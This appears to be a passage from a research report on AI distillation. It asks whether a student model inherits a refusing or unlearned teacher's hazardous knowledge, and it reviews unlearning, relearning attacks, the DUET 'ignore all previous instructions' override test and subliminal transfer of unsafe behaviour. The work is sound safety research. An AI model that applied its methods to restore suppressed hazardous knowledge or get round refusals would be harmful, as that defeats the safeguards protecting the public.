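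### Readier to answer, or worse at recognizing harm

A student can refuse less because it has become readier to answer everything, or because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a mathematical model that would separate these. Let R be the probability that a model answers a harmless request and S the probability that it refuses a harmful one. In their model,

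$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K$$

where K measures how well the model discriminates between the two kinds of request. Changing only the general tendency to refuse moves R and S in opposite directions and leaves K as it was. Du and colleagues checked this against published data on a model with an adjustable refusal threshold. K stayed close to 3.47 across the settings, with a standard deviation of 0.16. At that value, a model that answers 85% of harmless requests refuses about 85% of harmful ones, and a model that answers 95% refuses only about 63%.

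If a student's refusals of harmful requests fell from 85% to 63% and its answers to harmless ones rose from 85% to 95%, it would only have become readier to answer. If its refusals fell by the same amount but its answers to harmless requests stayed at 85%, it would have become worse at recognizing harm. Du and colleagues' model also predicts that K settles at a fixed value over repeated rounds of distillation, or falls to zero if each student is too small. When K is zero, a student answers harmful requests as often as harmless ones. These predictions could be tested, but Budathoki and colleagues don't report how often their students answered harmless requests, so K can't be calculated from their results. Du and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

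### Separating willingness from knowledge

The judges in these studies make the same simplification. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to count a reply as unsafe if it contained unsafe content or responded directly to an unsafe request, so a confident but useless recipe could count. The number that matters for hazardous knowledge is a product of two others:

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

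Suppose a student answers 5 of 100 questions about baking, gets 3 of them (60%) right, and refuses the rest. After distillation it answers 40 and gets 24 right, which is still 60%. It gives eight times as many correct answers but knows no more about baking. Another student might still answer 5 questions after distillation, but with 90% of its answers correct. It has learned a good deal, though counting the questions it answers would show no change.

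The most direct check is to compare the student's accuracy on a knowledge test such as WMDP before and after distillation. Epifantsev and colleagues found that refusals interfered little with multiple-choice scores in two refusing models. Budathoki and colleagues scored usefulness by word overlap between a student's replies and reference answers, which reflects style as well as content. Zhang and colleagues tested school mathematics, and all three students got worse, by 4.6 to 7.8 points. The students don't seem to have absorbed a stronger model's knowledge, but mathematics is a poor substitute for a test on the hazardous subjects.

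Two other studies measured both behaviour and ability. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students trained on an unsafe teacher's filtered data behaved unsafely 34.3 points more often in one setting, though the results varied a lot between training runs. Their general ability barely changed. They scored 65.7% on MMLU, against 68.4% for the baseline, and the same or slightly higher on two other general tests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses four benchmarks of harmful requests and four general tests to evaluate students whose teacher had learned safe behaviour during pre-training. Neither study's tests were designed to measure hazardous knowledge, and general tests can miss a gain on one narrow subject.

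Budathoki and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both started from finished chat models, so a harmful answer after distillation may not come from the teacher at all. A student that never saw the subject would give clearer evidence. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) distilled safety reasoning from seven stronger teachers into six students, and traced the remaining unsafe behaviour to the students' own base models. That supports the view that these students already had what they needed to give unsafe replies.

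A small experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues shows how to test whether a student has gained knowledge from its teacher. They trained a teacher on text by Shakespeare to complete "th" with "a" instead of "e". The sequence "tha" never occurs in the dataset, so a student couldn't have learned it from there. Distilled students wrote "tha" more often than students trained without a teacher and students whose teacher contained no information, especially when the teacher's part of the loss was weighted heavily. This was an easy case, because the teacher openly passed on a single wrong letter in a text where "th" is very common. A refused answer about a hazardous subject has none of these advantages, but the same design would work for it.

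The remaining check is to distill from a control teacher that refuses in the same way but has never learned the subject. If its students lose as many refusals as those of a teacher that has, the loss is a side effect of distillation. Neither study of refusal loss included this control. Budathoki and colleagues partly fill the gap with students fine-tuned without a teacher, which show how much the data alone weakened refusals. Zhang and colleagues compared their students only with the same models before training, so they can't separate the influence of o1-mini from the effect of fine-tuning on refusals written by any model.

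Researchers can also make the students equally willing to answer before comparing their knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards and then scores its knowledge, its compliance and the general quality of its text separately. Running these tests on a student before and after distillation would show whether its answers had become more accurate or only more frequent. FAR.AI reports that dangerous capabilities grow with a model's size. Teachers are usually larger than their students, so they probably have hazardous knowledge that their students lack, and a student's refusal rate doesn't show how much of that knowledge it has acquired.

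## Does knowledge suppressed in the teacher reappear in the student?

In the closest published experiment, knowledge that researchers had suppressed in the teachers mostly did not reappear in their students. But the researchers had suppressed it by unlearning, which changed the teachers' probabilities on any text about the unwanted subject. Ordinary refusal training changes a teacher's probabilities mainly where someone makes a request, so the result probably doesn't apply when a refusing teacher is distilled on text about the subject.

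### Distilling a teacher that has unlearned Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built small models with one skill to keep and one to remove. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and arithmetic problems, then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Because they controlled all the training text, they could also train models without the unwanted skill in their training data.

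They used three unlearning methods, with labelled examples that made up less than 0.01% of the pre-training data. GradDiff raises the next-token loss on examples of the unwanted skill and lowers it on examples of the wanted one. MaxEnt trains the model to give every token the same probability on unwanted text. The third method, RMU, adds noise to the hidden states, which made the logit lens fail, as an earlier section described.

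Lee and colleagues then trained randomly initialized models to match the unlearned teachers' output probabilities, with forward KL as the only loss. They used the same text mixture the teachers were pre-trained on, so half of the language student's text was Korean.

The paper's appendix reports that the teacher's loss on Korean test text was 3.47 before unlearning and 12.38 after MaxEnt. A loss of 3.47 means that the teacher typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3%. A model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the Gemma 2 vocabulary the researchers used would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean had become almost uniform. Its loss on English had hardly changed (4.94 before and 4.99 after). This student read a great deal of Korean, but at nearly every position the teacher's predictions it was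 trained to copy contained almost no information about the language.

This protection depends on the loss used to train the student. Many developers add next-token prediction to the KL loss, and then the Korean text would teach the student directly. If the two losses have equal weight, the formula from the section on facts puts the student's target for the correct Korean token at about 50%, even if the teacher gives it almost no probability. Lee and colleagues didn't test a mixed loss, but one would probably have undone much of the unlearning.

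### How fast the students relearned

To find out whether a skill was gone or only suppressed, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the unwanted subject for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They did this at ten learning rates and reported the best score among them at each point in training, to imitate an attacker who finds the best learning rate.

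The unlearned teachers regained the skill quickly, and the students distilled from them regained it much more slowly. The test compares how much of a head start each model has. Some students relearned almost as slowly as the clean models, which is the best result the test allows, because a clean model has to learn the skill from nothing. The skill could still come back in these students. Even the clean arithmetic model reached 50% under the strongest relearning test, as one of the researchers noted in the discussion under their LessWrong post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*.

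In the best cases, the student had almost no head start over the clean model, though it should have had one if the teacher's probabilities had carried much of its suppressed Korean. This is the strongest evidence so far that a student doesn't automatically inherit what its teacher's weights contain. However, the models were small and weak. Even before unlearning, the language teacher typically gave the correct next token in English a probability of only 0.7%.

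### The same outputs from different weights

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the student's starting weights matter so much. They trained two students to match a clean teacher model on both English and Korean. One student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, with a KL divergence close to zero.

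When the researchers then fine-tuned both students on Korean, the one that had started with the knowledge regained it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the clean teacher. The arithmetic models behaved the same way. Before relearning, the two students had given nearly identical probabilities on text in both languages, so the researchers couldn't have told from those probabilities which student still had Korean in its weights.

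A developer who distils into a student that already has hazardous knowledge therefore can't count on a clean teacher to remove it. This applies to the finished chat models used as students in the experiments on lost refusals. A low score on a knowledge test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, so tests of distilled students should include relearning.

In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's lead author concludes that robust unlearning may be impossible without a lot of compute. He argues that sufficient damage to the weights that support a capability is necessary for removing it, but doesn't guarantee removal. He also speculates that a student with new weights learns only the behaviour that its teacher's outputs express, because it has nothing else to build on. If so, distilling a teacher that behaves well could also produce a student without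 the teacher's hidden unsafe traits.

The essay supports this with subliminal learning, which it says fails when the teacher and student start from different weights. Experiments by Tang and colleagues weaken that support, because preferences passed between different models when the students trained on full probabilities. The argument also depends on how much knowledge the teacher's outputs reveal on the transfer text, which may be a lot even if the teacher refuses hazardous requests.

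### A teacher that hadn't forgotten enough

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. Before unlearning, the model answered 87% of multiplication and division problems correctly. MaxEnt reduced this to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80%. RMU reduced it to 6.8% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at only 62%. The RMU teacher's student still relearned more slowly than its teacher, but it was much less resistant to relearning than the other arithmetic students.

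Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of distillation can depend on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the LessWrong post, they add that a student may be able to learn a skill from the teacher's logits even if the teacher no longer shows it. For example, if a teacher gives "54" a probability of 30% as the answer to 7 × 8 and "56" a probability of 20%, its answer is marked wrong, but the student still learns that 56 is a likely answer. The 6.8% counts only the problems the teacher got right, so it may understate how much knowledge remained in the teacher's probabilities.

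This is one case, and the researchers didn't measure the teacher's probabilities for right answers that it ranked second or third. But this result is the closest to the situation this report covers, in which a teacher rarely gives an answer but still ranks it above most alternatives.

### Damaging the weights instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher, a method they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student's starting weights are

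$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where θ_teacher contains the unlearned teacher's weights, N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the teacher to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. When both are 1, the student starts from random weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, it keeps 40% of the value of each weight and adds a little noise. The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities until it has recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill, or has gone through the pre-training data once.

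More damage made students slower to relearn the suppressed knowledge, but repairing them took more computation. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably in the language task, while arithmetic needed 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. One commenter on LessWrong found this disappointing, because getting halfway to the clean model's resistance took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

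Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on hazardous subjects, using WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google trained on two trillion tokens. They used MaxEnt or RMU to make the model unlearn biology or cybersecurity, shrank every weight by 25% without adding noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens. That text was 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia, 29% instructions and replies written by other language models, and a small remainder of Wikipedia questions.

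The UNDO models relearned the WMDP subjects more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, for every combination of subject and unlearning method. But their average score on MMLU, the broad exam, was about 5 points lower. In a comparison of settings, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49% when the researchers shrank the weights by 25%, to 37% at 35%, and to 25%, the level of guessing, at 60%. They think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Google's pre-training, whereas an α of 0.6 in the small experiments had needed 20% to 35%. Given the loss in general ability, UNDO was not clearly better than the other unlearning methods they tried on WMDP.

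The WMDP experiment is less informative about leaks than the Korean one. Each of the student's weights started with three quarters of the teacher's value, so the student didn't lack the knowledge to begin with. The experiment tested whether damage and distillation could weaken knowledge already in the weights. Some of the slower relearning may come from the student's general loss of ability.

### Why a refusing teacher is a different case

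An unlearned teacher and a refusing teacher can have opposite effects on a student trained on text about the suppressed subject. On the web page about bread, a teacher that has unlearned baking with MaxEnt would give "yeast" roughly the same probability as every other token, about one in 256,000, so its student would learn nothing about yeast. A refusing teacher may still give "yeast" a high probability there, for the reasons given in earlier sections, and its student would then learn the fact.

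A commenter on LessWrong made the same point about Lee and colleagues' method. He argued that refusal training wouldn't help a developer who distils on pre-training text, because it often changes only the first few tokens of a response. The measurements by Qi and colleagues support his argument, but only indirectly. Confirming it would require comparing base and refusing models on ordinary documents about the subject, which anyone with open models could do fairly easily.

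The table shows what this implies for each kind of transfer text, assuming that the student lacks the knowledge and trains with the KL loss alone. The entry for an unlearned teacher and the subject's own text comes directly from the experiments by Lee and colleagues, and the others are inferences.

| Transfer text | Unlearned teacher | Refusing teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the subject | The student learns little, if the unlearning was thorough | The student probably learns much of the subject |
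| Refused requests and refusals | The student learns little about the subject | The student learns to refuse, and rarely anything more |
| Answers that the student writes itself | The teacher gives little useful correction | The teacher may correct the student token by token |
| Text on neighbouring subjects | Depends on how far the unlearning spread | Some facts may pass where the text leads up to them |
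| Text on unrelated subjects | Probably very little | Probably very little |

*DUET* (2026) trains a student on the logits of a teacher that has only been told in its prompt to refuse. When tested on 500 questions about the Harry Potter books, with an added instruction to ignore all previous instructions, the teacher stopped refusing and the student did not. So a student can learn to refuse from logits, and its refusals can be harder to override than the teacher's. But *DUET* is an unlearning method, meant for students that already know the books. The test also involved no further training, so it could miss knowledge that the student still has, as with the student that matched a clean teacher and then regained its Korean.

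The risk with answers that the student writes itself also arises in practice. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a student that handles both images and text on its own replies, scored by a teacher. When a reply contains part of the answer that the student is supposed to forget, the teacher tends to complete it. The method therefore edits the teacher's probabilities before the student trains on them. It always sets the probability of the answer's first token to zero, sets the probabilities of later tokens to zero only where the text so far matches the beginning of the answer, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

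In the password example, this would remove "marigold" from the teacher's probabilities after "Sure", which neither a text filter nor a top-k cut would do. But the developer needs a list of every answer and all its other names. Making that list is feasible for a password or a person's name and much harder for a whole field of knowledge, where the same fact can be worded in countless ways.

### When the transfer text leaves the subject out

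A developer worried about hazardous knowledge would normally remove the subject from the transfer text. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind the Korean experiment describes two preliminary experiments that did this, leaving the teacher's probabilities as the only possible source of the removed skill. The method worked when the team filtered out Korean and distilled on the rest. It failed in a setting built on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, where the student did well on the removed material.

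The researcher's explanation is that English and Korean text have very little in common, while the removed stories and the remaining ones were probably much alike, so the teacher's predictions on the remaining ones were enough. She gives the example of a company with data centres in two places. If a developer deletes every sentence that mentions one place but keeps a sentence about the other, the teacher will still give both names a high probability where the remaining name appears, and the student will learn both, by the same mechanism as on the edited page about bread.

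These experiments are weak evidence about how much would leak from a large teacher, because the models were tiny and the team published no figures. The results are consistent with the random-label experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová, in which students learned held-out examples that closely resembled their training data. Hazardous biology is probably more like the removed stories than like Korean, because it shares most of its vocabulary and methods with ordinary microbiology, which a developer would want the student to know.

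The same post reports that unlearning in the teacher didn't fully solve the problem in stories either. The team used unlearning to suppress the teacher's ability to tell stories about trees, then distilled its logits into a small student. The student could still relearn the ability quickly, unlike a model trained on filtered data. An unlearning method has to find every context in which the teacher's outputs would reveal the knowledge, and it may miss some when the unwanted subject is mixed into ordinary text.

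### What a student trained on filtered data lacks

A test for leaks needs a student that doesn't already have the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed how to make one at a useful scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on data they had filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and restored those it labeled harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

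O'Brien and colleagues also made WMDP harder to pass by guessing, because they found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on its biology questions. They kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and built a second, cloze test of 1,076 questions in which the prompt doesn't list the options. The evaluator instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze test, and their general ability didn't noticeably suffer.

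The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work of Lee and colleagues as a proof of concept with small models and at most 500 steps of relearning, so it is unclear whether a distilled student would resist relearning equally well.

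This resistance suggests that knowledge is likely to leak slowly through unrelated text. If 305 million tokens about the subject restore only part of the knowledge, a student would presumably need far more tokens on other subjects, where the teacher's probabilities carry only faint traces of it. But a full distillation run can use hundreds of billions of tokens, and at each position the student learns from a whole probability distribution instead of a single token.

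The filtered models lack stored knowledge of the subject, but they answered questions about it well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A student with filtered pre-training could therefore use a hazardous document it is given even if its teacher leaked nothing, so a test for leaks has to use questions without supporting text.

In one failed experiment, they trained models on documents that another model had rewritten to contain false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to learn. This training often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. A distilled student could similarly gain a few points without learning any correct facts if its teacher's probabilities make biological terms more familiar.

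### The missing experiment

The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so much of the material for a direct test already exists. The test needs students whose pre-training data left out the subject, and four teachers that differ only in how their knowledge of it was acquired or suppressed.

| Teacher | How to make it | What its students would show |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pre-train on unfiltered text | How much knowledge passes when nothing hides it |
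| Refusing | Give the base teacher refusal training | Whether refusal training reduces the leak |
| Unlearned | Apply MaxEnt or a similar method to the base teacher | Whether suppression on all text reduces it further |
| Clean | Pre-train on filtered text, then give the same refusal training | How much students gain without any hazardous knowledge in the teacher |

The released models didn't go through ordinary instruction tuning, so the researchers would have to add the refusal training themselves. They should also check whether the models share starting weights. If the student shares them with the refusing teacher, subliminal learning could make the leak larger than it would be for most developers. If the student shares them only with the clean teacher, the comparison would be biased the other way. Training students from new random weights would avoid both problems but take more compute.

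Each teacher would then train students through one of three signals: sampled text, its top 256 probabilities or its full probabilities. The transfer text would cover only unrelated subjects in one version, add harmless biology in a second, and add dangerous requests with the teacher's replies in a third. A fourth version, with documents on the subject itself, would show the largest possible leak. Four teachers, three signals and four kinds of text make 48 students before any repeats, so it would be sensible to begin with small models and a harmless subject, as Lee and colleagues did.

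The main result could be a single ratio, similar to the one that König and colleagues used for refusals:

$$L = \frac{a_{\text{student of refusing}} - a_{\text{student of clean}}}{a_{\text{refusing teacher}} - a_{\text{clean teacher}}}$$

Here a is accuracy on the cloze test. As an invented example, if the refusing teacher scores 50%, the clean teacher 26%, and their students 32% and 26%, then L is 6/24, or 0.25, so a quarter of the teacher's extra knowledge has passed to its student. With 1,076 questions, chance alone gives each student's score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap between two students would need to be about 4 points to be convincing. Detecting a smaller leak, and separating it from differences between training runs, would require repeated runs.

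Every student should also be trained on the missing subject for several thousand steps to measure how quickly it relearns the material, because two students may both score at chance even though one has acquired enough related knowledge to learn the subject in half the time. The researchers would also measure MMLU accuracy and count refusals.

Comparing the signals would show where the leak is. If students gain hazardous knowledge from the refusing teacher's full probabilities but not from its top 256, the knowledge is in the probabilities of tokens the teacher ranks lower, and sharing only the top 256 would be a simple defence. If the top 256 are enough, the teacher must be giving hazardous tokens substantial probability somewhere in the transfer text, and the developer could search for those positions. If students of the refusing and base teachers gain equally, refusal training has not reduced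 the leak, and the developer would need an unlearned or clean teacher instead.
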